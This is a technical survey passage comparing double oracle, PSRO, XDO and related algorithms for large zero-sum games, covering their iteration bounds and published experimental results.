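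Sampling from an optimal mixture proves that the small mixture exists, but it requires knowing the optimal mixture. Multiplicative weights, a no-regret algorithm, finds a small mixture without that knowledge. Each player starts with equal weights on all strategies, draws one strategy per round, and lowers the weight of each strategy according to how badly it would have done. After a number of rounds proportional to (log N)/ε², the average of the strategies drawn is very probably an approximate equilibrium, and its support is small because each round adds at most one strategy per player. But the algorithm updates all N weights in every round. With 2⁴⁰ strategies, it needs only thousands of rounds, each with about a trillion updates.

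Double oracle and PSRO avoid these updates by computing only best responses. As a result, they may take a long time to add a useful strategy because some other strategy always earns slightly more.

### When only one player has many strategies

Hazan and Koren's bound applies when both players have N strategies. In the single-oracle algorithm, one player has a list short enough to write out. Suppose this is the column player, with n strategies. For a column mixture q, let f(q) be the payoff of the row player's best response. Each row's payoff is a linear function of q, and f is the highest of these functions at every point:

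f(q) = max over rows i of (Aq)ᵢ.

The column player wants the q that makes f as small as possible.

The single-oracle algorithm is Kelley's cutting-plane method applied to f. *Complexity of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (2019) describes the method for general convex functions. At each point, it adds a linear function that touches f there and never lies above it, then moves to the point that minimizes the maximum of the linear functions added so far. In the game, each linear function is the payoff of a best-response row. According to *An optimal variant of Kelley's cutting-plane method* (2014), Kelley introduced the method, and Cheney and Goldstein discovered it independently.

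The known bound on the number of iterations is exponential in the number of variables. The proof, like Adam and colleagues' for continuous games, relies on each new point lying some minimum distance from all earlier ones. The number of points that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. *Complexity of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* adds that this exponential dependence does not seem possible to improve in general. In a matrix game, the number of rows also limits the number of iterations, so a run can take exponentially many iterations in n only if the row player has exponentially many strategies.

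*Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) notes that Kelley's method is typically unstable, particularly when several points minimise the current approximation. In its experiments on minimising set functions, choosing a minimiser with an interior-point method, which stays away from the corners of the set of solutions, led to a better next cut than choosing a corner. The corresponding choice in a game is among several equally good mixtures for the column player. The experiments did not involve games, but they suggest preferring a more evenly spread mixture to an extreme one.

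Other methods do better than Kelley's in the worst case. *An optimal variant of Kelley's cutting-plane method* modifies the steps and achieves the best possible convergence rate for a broad class of convex functions, but for problems without the constraint that the variables form a probability distribution. *Solving Zero-Sum Games Using Best-Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* gives efficient algorithms for zero-sum games in which one player has n strategies and the other has any number, provided that an oracle can find the second player's best response in time polynomial in n.

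## Which versions have better guarantees, and at what cost?

The methods so far treat a policy as a single item, even when it consists of many separate decisions. In a game tree, a program can instead combine actions from different policies. This gives much better bounds on the number of iterations, but each iteration takes more work.

### One policy for several games

*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game that contains several copies of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses a copy, both players see the choice, and they play that copy once. With two copies, player 1 has 6 pure strategies, one for each pair of copy and gesture. Player 2 must plan a gesture for each copy and so has 3 × 3 = 9. With *m* copies and *a* actions in each, player 2 has *a*ᵐ pure strategies. For twenty copies of rock-paper-scissors, that is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

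In 150 trials on the version with two copies, PSRO started from random strategies and used exact best responses. It added all six of player 1's strategies in every trial and all nine of player 2's in 122 trials.

An equilibrium needs only three strategies per player. Player 2 can choose rock in both copies, paper in both or scissors in both, each with probability 1/3, so that Player 1 earns 0 on average in either copy. Player 1 can play rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each in a single copy. PSRO added the other strategies because of how it searches.

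Larger versions don't need many strategies either. With 20 copies, a plan for player 2 consists of 40 numbers, two probabilities per copy (the third follows from them). By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most 41 pure strategies can produce any such plan. McAleer and colleagues prove that 41 can be necessary. In their proof, chance picks one of 20 matching games with three actions each, and the payoffs are adjusted so that each game has its own equilibrium. PSRO then needs at least 41 iterations.

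This lower bound is only linear in the number of games. The experiment suggests that PSRO may need far more iterations, but a test with nine strategies cannot show how that number grows. Zhang and Sandholm's later exponential lower bound for zero-sum trees requires adversarial choices.

### Mixing at every information set

In PSRO, a player draws one policy from its mixture at the start of the game and follows it to the end. Suppose player 2's population consists of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". Player 2 must play rock with the same probability in every copy. If paper beat rock by 2 in one copy, the equilibrium there would be 1/4 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/2 scissors, while the other copies would still need equal thirds. No mixture of the three policies can match the equilibrium in every copy.

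McAleer and colleagues propose extensive-form double oracle (XDO), which mixes separately at each information set. Its metagame is the original game tree, restricted at each information set to the actions that at least one policy in the population chooses there. The three policies above therefore make all three gestures available in every copy. With 20 copies, player 2 can use all 3.5 billion pure strategies.

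Each iteration has three steps:

1. Solve this metagame to within ε, for example with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).
2. Find each player's best response in the full game.
3. Stop if neither response gains more than ε. Otherwise, add the new policies and the actions they use.

A response that gains more than ε must use at least one new action, because no combination of the available actions gains that much. The number of iterations therefore cannot exceed the number of missing actions plus one. With 20 copies of rock-paper-scissors, player 2 has 60 actions in the tree and player 1 has 80, counting the 20 choices of copy. Player 2's first policy makes 20 actions available and player 1's makes 21, which leaves 40 + 59 = 99 missing, so XDO needs at most 100 iterations.

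XDO often needs fewer iterations, because one policy can add a new action at many information sets. In the unadjusted matching games, where all the games are identical and each has n actions, XDO finishes in at most 2n iterations, regardless of the number of games.

In the 20-state version of the zero-sum tree from Zhang and Sandholm's Theorem 3.5, each player has 20 information sets with two actions each, so at most 40 actions are missing at the start. XDO therefore needs at most 41 iterations, however it breaks ties, while ordinary double oracle can take more than 524,288. No such upper bound is known for α-double oracle.

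The bound depends on the size of the tree, so it doesn't help when the tree is exponentially large. In the bigger-number game with 20 bits, each player has about a million information sets, one for each string of bits chosen so far. Suppose both players start with 0, and every policy chooses 0 at the information sets it does not reach. Each best response then makes exactly one new number available, and XDO also goes up from 0 to 1,048,575 one number at a time.

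### Adding sequences instead of policies

Sequence-form double oracle, which Bošanský and colleagues introduced in 2014, adds even smaller pieces. From each best response, it adds only the sequences of actions that the player would carry out. Each iteration before the last adds at least one sequence, and the number of sequences grows linearly with the tree, so the number of iterations grows at most linearly too.

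The players' sequences may not fit together. Suppose player 1 adds "choose copy 2, then paper" while player 2 has sequences only for copy 1. The metagame then has no move for player 2 in copy 2, so the program ends the tree there with a temporary leaf and a provisional payoff until player 2 adds a suitable sequence. XDO avoids this problem because each policy specifies an action at every decision point, but its metagames are larger.

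Earlier methods for game trees kept at least one player's strategies whole. Bošanský and colleagues trace the idea to a 1992 algorithm by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo, which used something like the sequence form for one player and added the opponent's strategies as constraints. McMahan and Gordon later limited the population by replacing the least-used strategies with their average, a single mixed strategy. This saved memory, but the algorithm could take several hours to reach a small error even in a small game.

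In tests on border-patrol games, poker and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, sequence-form double oracle needed only a fraction of the sequences. It was much faster than solving the full linear program when an equilibrium needed few sequences, and it used much less memory even when an equilibrium needed many. CFR's bounds on the game's value were similar or slightly better at first, but then improved slowly, and sequence-form double oracle found the exact solution much sooner.

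### What mixing at each information set costs

In McAleer and colleagues' tests on Leduc hold'em, XDO was less exploitable after 7 iterations than PSRO was after 150. Sequence-form double oracle needed more iterations than XDO because it adds fewer actions at a time. In their tests with 2 to 128 matching games, XDO and CFR still reached low exploitability when there were many games, but PSRO did not.

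However, each XDO iteration takes much more computation, because the program has to solve a game tree. XDO saves work only if the metagame stays much smaller than the full game. The researchers therefore tested a version of Leduc in which every action has an identical copy. A good solver can ignore the copies, but CFR updates all of them. XDO reached lower exploitability than CFR+, a faster form of CFR, for the same number of game states visited. Its advantage shrank when the oracle chose at random between identical actions, because it then added some of the copies to the metagame.

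Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that that comparison did not count the states XDO visits when it searches for best responses.

McAleer and colleagues also developed a neural version, NXDO. A program cannot list continuous actions at each information set, so NXDO lets a player choose, at every move, which policy from the population will pick the next action. It outperformed PSRO on a game in which two players adjust 16 numbers at once to raise or lower a score, though the researchers had to estimate exploitability by training opponents. It was less competitive in ordinary Kuhn and Leduc poker, because solving the metagame took longer than training nearly all the policies that such small games need. The number of choices at each move also grows with the population, so the metagame can eventually become harder to solve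 than the original game.

### How accurately to solve each metagame

Tang and colleagues object that XDO may spend far too long on its metagames. In their account, XDO starts with an error threshold ε₀ and halves it each time it finishes a metagame. Under the known bound for CFR, halving the error takes four times as many passes through the tree. With r metagames, the last may therefore take about 4ʳ times as many passes as the first.

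Let S be the number of information sets and a the largest number of actions at any of them. Counting each visit to an information set as one sample, Tang and colleagues' bound for XDO grows like

r·a·S³/ε² + 4ʳ·a·S³/ε₀².

Since r can be as large as S, the second term can be exponential in S. In tests, XDO used 16 metagames to get within 0.001 of an equilibrium in Leduc and 34 in Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game. The factor 4ʳ is about 4.3 billion for 16 metagames and 3 × 10²⁰ for 34.

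The objection applies only to one way of setting XDO's threshold. Starting from 0.35, nine halvings bring the threshold below 0.001, and further halvings just make the program solve its metagames more accurately than the user needs. If the program stops halving at the target error, the exponential term disappears. The published description of XDO uses a fixed threshold. Tang and colleagues took the halving from the program's code, while the paper's appendix describes multiplying the threshold by 0.98 each time. At that rate, 34 metagames raise the CFR bound by a factor of about 4. Also, the exponential term comes from a worst-case bound, and Tang and colleagues do not give a game on which XDO takes that long.

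Their alternative, periodic double oracle, has no accuracy threshold for the metagame. It runs c passes of CFR and then computes the best responses. If these contain a new action, it expands the metagame and restarts CFR. Otherwise, it continues CFR for another c passes. The output is the average strategy since the last expansion.

The argument for a polynomial bound is short. After a number of passes proportional to a·S²/ε², the average strategy is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the current metagame. If the next check finds no new action, it is also an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game, and the program can stop. Each metagame that the program abandons must therefore have lasted no more than about a·S²/ε² + c passes. Multiplying by the number of metagames and the cost of a pass, and adding the cost of the best responses, gives a bound that grows like

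r·a·S³/ε² + c·r·S + r·a·S³/(c·ε²).

The second term comes from the passes made while waiting for the next check, and the third comes from the best responses. A larger c raises the second term and lowers the third.

With a check every 50 passes, periodic double oracle was far less exploitable than XDO in Kuhn poker with a large initial pot and in a version of Colonel Blotto where players take turns placing their forces. It also did better than CFR+ on Leduc with duplicate actions, and slightly better late in the run on ordinary Leduc. These results include the computation needed to find best responses. The best number of passes between checks, c, varied between games.

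By the same measure, CFR on the full game needs about a·S³/ε² samples, which is r times less than the main term for periodic double oracle. The bound therefore shows no advantage for double oracle unless the metagames stay small. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces S with X, the number of information sets in the final metagame, so the comparison is between r·X³ and S³. With 16 metagames, double oracle has the smaller bound only if X is less than about 40% of S. This comparison somewhat favors double oracle, because it assumes that a best response needs only X samples, although the oracle must also examine actions outside the metagame.

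The same paper proposes a rule for choosing c that makes the time between checks proportional to X_j·√a_j/ε, where X_j is the number of information sets in the current metagame, a_j is the largest number of actions, and ε is the target error. With 100 information sets, three actions and a target error of 0.01, this gives about 17,300 passes. CFR usually converges much faster than its bound guarantees, so the practical version checks more often. It can also carry over what CFR learned in the previous metagame. In a variant of Kuhn poker, this made the result up to 100 million times less exploitable, but there is no proof that it improves the bound.

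### Learning while the population grows

Dinh and colleagues designed online double oracle for matrix games. Each player updates a mixture over their population with multiplicative weights, the no-regret algorithm described in the previous section, instead of solving the metagame. After every round, each player finds a best response to the opponent's average play since the player's last addition. If the response is new, the player adds it and restarts with equal weights on the whole population.

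The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned over the same rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a player who uses multiplicative weights on i strategies for t rounds has a regret of at most √(t·ln(i)/2). While no new response appears, the best strategy in the full game is already in the population, so this also bounds the regret against the full game. Adding up the periods between additions gives at most √(T·k·ln(k)/2) over T rounds, where k is the size of the player's population at the end. (The proof overlooks the round that ends each period, which can add up to k to the total.)

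If both players learn this way, the sum of their gains from switching against the average mixtures is at most

√(k₁·ln(k₁)/(2T)) + √(k₂·ln(k₂)/(2T)).

With 100 strategies per player, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 92,000 rounds. Each round normally requires two best responses, so reaching it would take far too long if each response took hours to train. Dinh and colleagues therefore also let a player wait until a new response would have gained enough over the current period. This adds (√k₁ + √k₂)/√T to the bound.

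In exchange, whatever the opponent does, the player is guaranteed to earn nearly as much per round over many rounds as the best fixed reply would have earned. An equilibrium mixture guarantees only the value of the game.

### Reconstructing a new strategy's past

Restarting with equal weights discards what the player has learned about the older strategies. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang et al.) avoids this by giving each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start. The player can find this weight without replaying the earlier rounds. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, the strategy's total payoff over τ rounds would have been exactly τ times its payoff against the opponent's average play, which takes only one payoff calculation.

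Suppose two older strategies have weights 2 and 1, and a new one has a reconstructed weight of 3. Virtual double oracle plays them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, while online double oracle would restart with probability 1/3 on each. Adding the new strategy doubles the total weight from 3 to 6, and Wang and colleagues call the logarithm of this ratio, ln 2, the insertion cost. A strategy that receives almost all the probability when it is added has a high insertion cost, because the player would have done much better with it earlier.

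If each player's insertion costs plus a small starting term total at most c·k for some constant c, then the sum of the gains is at most 2√(2ck/T), where payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and k is the size of the larger final population. This c is unrelated to the checking interval above. On the same payoff scale, the bound for online double oracle is 2√(2k·ln(k)/T). The first bound has c in place of ln k, so it is better only if c < ln k.

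In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the largest value of c was about 0.7 in Kuhn poker and 1.0 in Leduc. In matrix games with random payoffs, it rose from 2.8 with 25 strategies per player to 4.0 with 250. At c = 4, the new bound is better only if the population has more than about 55 strategies. Wang and colleagues also used a fixed learning rate, but the theorem requires the condition to hold at a rate that depends on k and T. The new bound covers only gains from strategies in the final populations, whereas online double oracle's bound covers the full game.

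Full reconstruction can also make a player rely too heavily on the past. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a discounted version that evens out the reconstructed weights. With exact responses in four-card Goofspiel, exploitability after 200 responses per player was 0.172 for online double oracle, 0.130 for virtual double oracle and 0.113 for the discounted version. Wang and colleagues chose the discount after seeing the results. With imperfect responses, virtual double oracle was worse than online double oracle on both this game and Leduc.

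Ordinary double oracle reached 0.012 on the same game and had the lowest exploitability on all six games in the comparison. It solves each metagame exactly, which takes little time when the metagame is a small matrix. Dinh and colleagues had found online double oracle faster, but they made ordinary double oracle solve its metagames with multiplicative weights and counted every step. Which method looks better thus depends partly on whether computing responses or running learning steps takes more computation.

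### Why these rates do not escape the lower bounds

Both rates depend on k, which can be exponential in the length of the game's description. They therefore don't rule out exponentially long runs, even though neither contains the number of pure strategies in the full game.

In the bigger-number game, online double oracle adds a number in every round. When both players have the numbers from 0 to M and have just restarted with equal weights, the only best response is M + 1, so both add it and restart. With 20 bits, a run that starts from 0 therefore takes 1,048,575 rounds to reach the top number. Until then, k grows as fast as T, so k·ln(k)/T does not shrink. The bound remains uninformative until about round 29 million.

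Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that k can equal the number of pure strategies in the worst case, but expect it to depend mainly on the size of the equilibrium's support. They found this in random matrix games, where k levelled off as they added strategies to the full game. The supports were small in 15 other games. For example, a game between 888 versions of the StarCraft program AlphaStar had a support of 3. But k can be large even when the support is small, as in the bigger-number game, which has a support of 1.

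### Adding randomised policies

A population can also be large because its members are pure strategies. In the guessing game with 30 bits, one policy that flips a fair coin for each bit can replace all 2³⁰ strings. In the game with copies of rock-paper-scissors, one policy that plays each move with probability 1/3 in every copy can replace the whole mixture.

Self-play PSRO uses this by adding, alongside each best response, an averaged strategy that can randomise at every information set. This requires each iteration to train a second policy and learn its average.

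Randomised policies remove the need for large populations, but they do not guarantee a short search. A policy that chooses every number equally often would help in the bigger-number game, but if the randomised policies use only numbers from 0 to M, no best response is higher than M + 1.

### When payoffs depend on a few numbers

In some games with exponentially many pure strategies, a player needs few oracle calls because the strategies are built from a small number of shared parts. For example, a road network may have billions of routes, but the travel time of each route is the sum of the travel times of its roads. With d roads, we can write a route as a list of d zeros and ones showing which roads it uses, and its expected travel time is a linear function of that list.

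Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed how to use this structure in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems* (2005). In each round, the player adds up the past costs of each road, adds a random amount to each total, and asks the oracle for the cheapest route. Because of the random amounts, adding one more round's costs rarely changes which route is cheapest, so the player usually picks the same route they would have picked after seeing those costs. A player who could always choose after seeing the costs would have no regret, so the actual regret is small.

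The average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, with a constant that depends on the size of the lists and the costs but not on the number of routes. If both players' strategies have this form, their average play approaches an equilibrium with one oracle call per player per round.

The sequence form gives every zero-sum tree with perfect recall this linear structure. In the m-state tree from Theorem 3.5, for instance, a policy is a list of 2m zeros and ones, two for each state. Kalai and Vempala's method reaches an error of ε in a number of rounds proportional to m/ε², so it needs on the order of m³ rounds to get below an exploitability of 2/m. Ordinary double oracle can remain at that level for 2ᵐ⁻¹ iterations.

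The method needs an oracle that can handle the random amounts as well as the opponent's mixture. For a route planner, this only means changing the road lengths. In a game tree, the program adds a random bonus to each of the player's own sequences.

The bigger-number games have no such short list. In the weak version, subtracting the row of payoffs for a number i from the row for i + 1 leaves 1 in columns i and i + 1 and 0 everywhere else. These n − 1 differences are linearly independent, so any linear description needs at least n − 1 numbers per strategy, which is more than a million with 20 bits. This is also why the method does not contradict Hazan and Koren's lower bound, which allows games without such structure.

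### What each bound counts

The bounds in the table use different units, so they are not directly comparable. One iteration of XDO may take thousands of passes of CFR, while one round of online double oracle takes a single update and two best responses. The letters have the same meanings as above, and the entries omit constant factors and smaller terms.

| Method | What the bound counts | Bound | Main cost or condition |
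|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle | Iterations | Number of pure strategies | Can be exponential in the size of the tree |
| Sequence-form double oracle | Iterations | Number of sequences | Solves a tree each time and adds few actions |
| XDO | Iterations | Number of actions in the tree | Solves a larger tree each time |
| XDO with unlimited halving | Samples | r·a·S³/ε² + 4ʳ·a·S³/ε₀² | Solves later metagames too accurately |
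| Periodic double oracle | Samples | r·a·S³/ε² | The user must choose how often to check |
| Online double oracle | Learning rounds | Error of √(k·ln(k)/T) | k can include every pure strategy |
| Virtual double oracle | Learning rounds | Error of √(k/T) | Needs low insertion costs and covers only strategies already found |
| Kalai and Vempala's method | Oracle calls | Polynomial in the length of the list and 1/ε | Needs linear payoffs and an oracle that accepts added noise |

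## How many iterations does it take in practice?

In published runs, double oracle usually takes far fewer iterations than in the worst cases. However, these runs cover very different kinds of games, and many papers report running time or training episodes instead of iterations.

### Robots and sensors

The original laser-tag experiments took between 14 and 47 iterations. McMahan and colleagues solved the same map at several resolutions and with different numbers of sensor placements. They compared the double oracle algorithm with a commercial solver that received the whole linear program:

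| Problem | Cells in the map | Sensor placements | Iterations | Double oracle | Full linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,430 | 32 | 15 | 1.9 s | 56.8 s |
| B | 2,430 | 328 | 47 | 8.4 s | 104.2 s |
| C | 7,426 | 136 | 30 | 10.5 s | 2,835.4 s |
| D | 15,255 | 32 | 14 | 10.2 s | 1,266.0 s |
| E | 15,255 | 92 | 30 | 18.3 s | 8,713.0 s |
| F | 60,794 | 16 | 17 | 39.8 s | Not attempted |
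| G | 60,794 | 32 | 15 | 41.1 s | Not attempted |

Double oracle was 476 times as fast as the commercial solver on problem E, but this overstates its advantage because the commercial solver ran low on memory on problems C, D and E. The double oracle times also leave out the overhead of calling the solver for each metagame. On A and B, where McMahan and colleagues report no memory problem, double oracle was 30 and 12 times as fast.

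The number of iterations generally rose with the number of placements but hardly depended on the size of the map. Problems A, D and G all have 32 placements and took 14 or 15 iterations, although G has 25 times as many cells as A. This pattern makes sense because a matrix game with 32 columns always has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most 32 strategies, however many rows there are.

The adversary's list was therefore short in every test. On problem F, 17 iterations were enough for the adversary to add all 16 placements. The experiments show that the algorithm can handle a huge number of routes, but they did not test games in which both players have exponentially many strategies.

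### Checkpoints on city roads

*A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) presents a game designed after the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. An attacker picks a route from the coast to a target, and the police place a limited number of checkpoints on roads. Both players have exponentially many strategies. In a network of 20 intersections with a road between every pair, there are about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints and 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes. Jain and colleagues' double oracle program, RUGGED, could find optimal strategies on maps of southern Mumbai, which has about 250 intersections and 600 streets. They still called the problem "extremely difficult to solve" and did not consider the program ready for the police to use.

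A follow-up paper, *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013), gave two reasons why RUGGED could not handle a whole city. Both players' best-response problems are NP-hard, and the method needs a "large number of iterations". The paper's new program, SNARES, looks for a good response with a fast heuristic and calls the exact oracle only if the heuristic finds no improvement. It also starts with a better population, built from the minimum cut, the smallest set of roads that separates the attacker's starting point from the most valuable target.

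The minimum cut also shows why equilibria on road networks can be small. Suppose there is one target and one checkpoint, and the minimum cut contains five roads. The police can place the checkpoint on each of these roads with probability 1/5. A standard theorem on network flows implies that five routes to the target share no road, and the attacker can choose each with probability 1/5. Neither player can do better, so this is an equilibrium in which each player uses only five strategies, even if the network has billions of routes.

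The solution is less simple when there are several targets of different value, but SNARES still benefited from starting with the most valuable one. Building the starting population from all the targets worked less well, and some simple ways of choosing that population made the program slower than starting from scratch. With these changes, SNARES solved the full road network of Mumbai, which has 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets.

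Yet *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017), which tests a faster approximate method, reports stopping SNARES after 10 hours on random networks of 250 nodes. The number of intersections is therefore a poor guide to running time. A long running time does not necessarily mean many iterations, because a single best response can take a long time to compute. Iterations can also slow down during a run. *Layered Graph Security Games* (2024) reports this for pursuit games, particularly on grids, and attributes it to the growing metagame.

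### Two counts from 2026

Wang and colleagues counted best-response calls in their inspection games. They accepted a solution when the gap between the bounds was at most 5% of the payoff scale. Every method except ordinary double oracle started with 50 strategies per player. On 150 of the largest games, with at most ten expansions allowed, the average numbers of calls were:

- 4.4 when a trained model chose the starting strategies
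- 9.3 when a hand-written rule chose them
- 14.0 when the program reused the strategies that had been useful most often in earlier games

Each check takes two calls, so these averages correspond to about 1.2, 3.7 and 6 expansions. With the trained model, all 150 runs reached the required accuracy, and each player's population typically ended with just over 50 strategies, about 0.5% of the 9,880 available. On games with 4,060 strategies per player, the trained model solved 88% within three expansions, while ordinary double oracle, which started with fewer strategies, solved only about 1 in 150. Runs were stopped after three expansions, so it is unknown how long the unsolved ones would have taken.

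The second count comes from *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*. Two attackers try to reach flags on a street map with 200 vertices, and two defenders try to catch them. The defenders follow a fixed rule, but the defending side can change their behaviour by hiding parts of the map from each of them, in up to 2⁴⁰⁰ ways. In one run, the equilibrium of the metagame went from two captures to none after seven iterations. But the attacking side had only three policies, so the defence had to counter at most three opponents.

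### Stratego and StarCraft

In the largest games, training a single response can take hours or days, as Dinh and colleagues note. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains several policies at the same time. The first trains against the meta-Nash equilibrium of the finished policies. Each of the others trains against a mixture that also includes the unfinished policies ahead of it. When the first policy stops improving, the program freezes it, and the next one, already partly trained, takes its place. If the responses are exact, the method has the same guarantee as double oracle, because every policy finishes its training against a fixed equilibrium.

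They tested the method on Barrage Stratego, in which each player has eight pieces and cannot see the ranks of the opponent's. The game tree is roughly 10⁵⁰ in size. After 820,000 training episodes, the mixture won an average of 71% of its games against four existing programs, ranging from 65% to 81%. They say such programs cannot beat even intermediate human players. The number of iterations cannot be worked out from the episode count, because each policy trains until it stops improving rather than for a fixed number of episodes.

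AlphaStar, the program that beat top human players at StarCraft II, trained a "league" of agents against a distribution of earlier agents, which resembles PSRO. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues explain in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the league also trained "exploiters" to cover different styles of play. An exploiter is similar to a best response, but the league was not a plain run of double oracle, so we can infer little from its success about how many iterations double oracle would need.

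### Do small equilibria explain the short runs?

A common explanation for short runs is that many games have an equilibrium with few strategies. Černý and colleagues give this as their reason for using double oracle on road networks. *GUARD* (2025) compared security games based on real data with randomised versions of the same games, and the equilibria of the realistic games used about 40% to 70% as many strategies as those of the randomised ones. Having fewer strategies would help, but a factor of about two is small compared with the gap between 15 iterations and a million.

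Dinh and colleagues measured the support in 15 payoff tables, including these:

| Game | Policies in the table | Size of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1,470 | 23 |
| Go on a 3 × 3 board | 1,933 | 13 |
| Colonel Blotto | 56 | 6 |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar agents) | 888 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 880 | 1 |

In seven of the 15 tables, the support was a single policy. By contrast, Dinh and colleagues cite a proof that the equilibrium of a large symmetric game with random payoffs uses about half of the strategies on average. Double oracle must add all of those strategies to find the exact equilibrium, so experiments on random matrices can make it look slower than it would be on the games in the table.

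Most of these tables contain only a sample of the game's policies. According to Czarnecki and colleagues, tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ pure strategies that behave differently, but its table has only 880. The support in the sample can differ from that in the full game. Connect Four has no hidden information, so working backwards from the end gives each player an optimal pure strategy. The full game therefore has an equilibrium with a support of 1, compared with 23 in the sample.

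Dinh and colleagues saw populations level off in random matrix games where they enlarged only one player's list. Keeping the other list fixed limits the size of the equilibrium for both players. Like the laser-tag tests, these experiments don't cover the case where both lists grow.

A more basic problem is that the size of the support gives only a lower bound on the number of iterations, so a run can be long even when the support is small, as the bigger-number game shows. To explain short runs, we must also explain why best responses quickly reach the strategies in the support.

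*Pipeline PSRO* gives a partial reason. McAleer and colleagues prove that in a symmetric zero-sum game, if the population lacks part of an equilibrium's support, at least one of the missing strategies does not lose to the current meta-Nash equilibrium. An oracle that returned any non-losing strategy could therefore find one of the missing strategies. A best-response oracle may not return it because another strategy earns more, as happens with the top number in the bigger-number game.

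In random games, McAleer and colleagues found that PSRO did better than adding pure strategies at random, and they conjectured that it converges faster in general. The bigger-number game is a counterexample when the run starts from 0. Double oracle adds all n − 1 other numbers before it finishes, while adding them in random order takes about n/2 additions on average to reach the top number.

### The spinning top

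Czarnecki and colleagues compare the arrangement of strategies in games that people enjoy playing to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, but many ways to play at a middling level.

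To test this, they collected about 1,000 agents per game, mostly from search programs of different strengths, and sorted them into groups called Nash clusters. The first cluster is the support of an equilibrium among all the agents. They found each later cluster by removing the agents already assigned and taking the support of an equilibrium among the rest. In the nine real games they studied, including Go on a small board and StarCraft II, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill and became smaller towards low and high skill.

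*JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in records of more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in records of human chess games, where no cluster had many more than 50 strategies. Simulated training on the chess data reached the strongest strategies when the starting population had at least 50 members.

Colonel Blotto does not have this shape. Its clusters keep growing as skill increases, because a strong player must mix over more and more ways to divide the army. The evidence for the other games depends on which agents were sampled. Czarnecki and colleagues chose agents that covered a wide range of skill, but they could not sample evenly from all possible strategies.

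Training needs a population because of the game's spinning-top structure. If a population contains a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member must belong to a higher cluster. A program can therefore keep making progress if its population is large enough to cover the widest cluster it meets. This population size doesn't determine how many levels the program must climb.

The bigger-number game is a spinning top with a width of 1 at every level and a height of 2ᵏ. A population of one is enough to make progress, but a run from the bottom still visits every level, so the width of the top cannot explain why a run is short. The payoffs and the oracle determine how far up each response goes, and therefore how long the run is.

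Czarnecki and colleagues suggest making each new agent the weakest one that beats the previous generation, because this is enough to cover one cluster after another. In the weak bigger-number game, this rule is the adversarial tie-breaking that makes double oracle take exponentially many iterations. In their training experiments, they also chose the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Large enough populations reached the best agents in almost all cases, but each game had only about 1,000 agents, and so at most about 1,000 levels.

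Real games can contain extremely long ladders. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that for any pattern of wins and losses we choose, Go has a set of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies whose results against each other follow it. Each strategy signals its own number by where it places its first stones. Once the players know each other's numbers, they look up who is supposed to win, and the other player loses on purpose. If the higher number is supposed to win, these strategies play the weak bigger-number game against each other.

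Double oracle may need far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ iterations on Go, because the oracle can choose from all strategies, including those that play well. Many of these beat the strategy for a given number just as surely as the strategy for the next number does. Czarnecki and colleagues expect the strategies in such long cycles to be weak and rarely used by people. A program that first imitates human players, as AlphaStar did, starts with stronger strategies and may avoid most of the weak ones.

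### What a slow run looks like from inside

A user who runs double oracle on the bigger-number game without knowing its structure will see exploitability stay at 2. Each new policy earns 2 against the one just before it but only 1 against every earlier one.

Other measures can make the same run look successful. Each new policy has a perfect win rate against all the earlier ones, so a skill rating calculated within the population rises throughout. Only a comparison with the full game shows that the latest policy is as exploitable as the first.

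The capture-the-flag run showed some of the same signs. Each new attacking policy received more weight than any other as soon as it entered the metagame. The expected number of captures rose above zero at iterations 1 and 3, when new attackers arrived, and fell back to zero at iterations 2 and 4, when the defence adapted. The researchers suggest that each defence was too specialised to the attackers it had trained against. The run soon ended because the attacking side had no more policies to add, but the pattern could have continued with a longer list.

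A flat exploitability curve can mean that the run is slow or that the solver is choosing a bad mixture from a good population, as in the guessing game when the picker always stays one string ahead. Population exploitability distinguishes the two cases, because it falls steadily in the guessing game but not in the bigger-number game. It doesn't predict how long a run will last, since a run with eight numbers and a run with a million look the same until the shorter one ends.

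### When a small gap means a weak oracle

With a learned oracle, a slow run can also appear to have converged when it hasn't. If training fails to find the next number in the bigger-number game, the measured gain drops to 0 while the exploitability stays at 2.

The same doubt applies to Barrage Stratego. McAleer and colleagues tracked exploitability by the payoff of each new response, which fell over time. The mixture may have become harder to beat, or the learner may have become worse at finding the mixture's weaknesses as the opponents grew more varied. The mixture beat existing programs, but an opponent trained for longer might still beat it.

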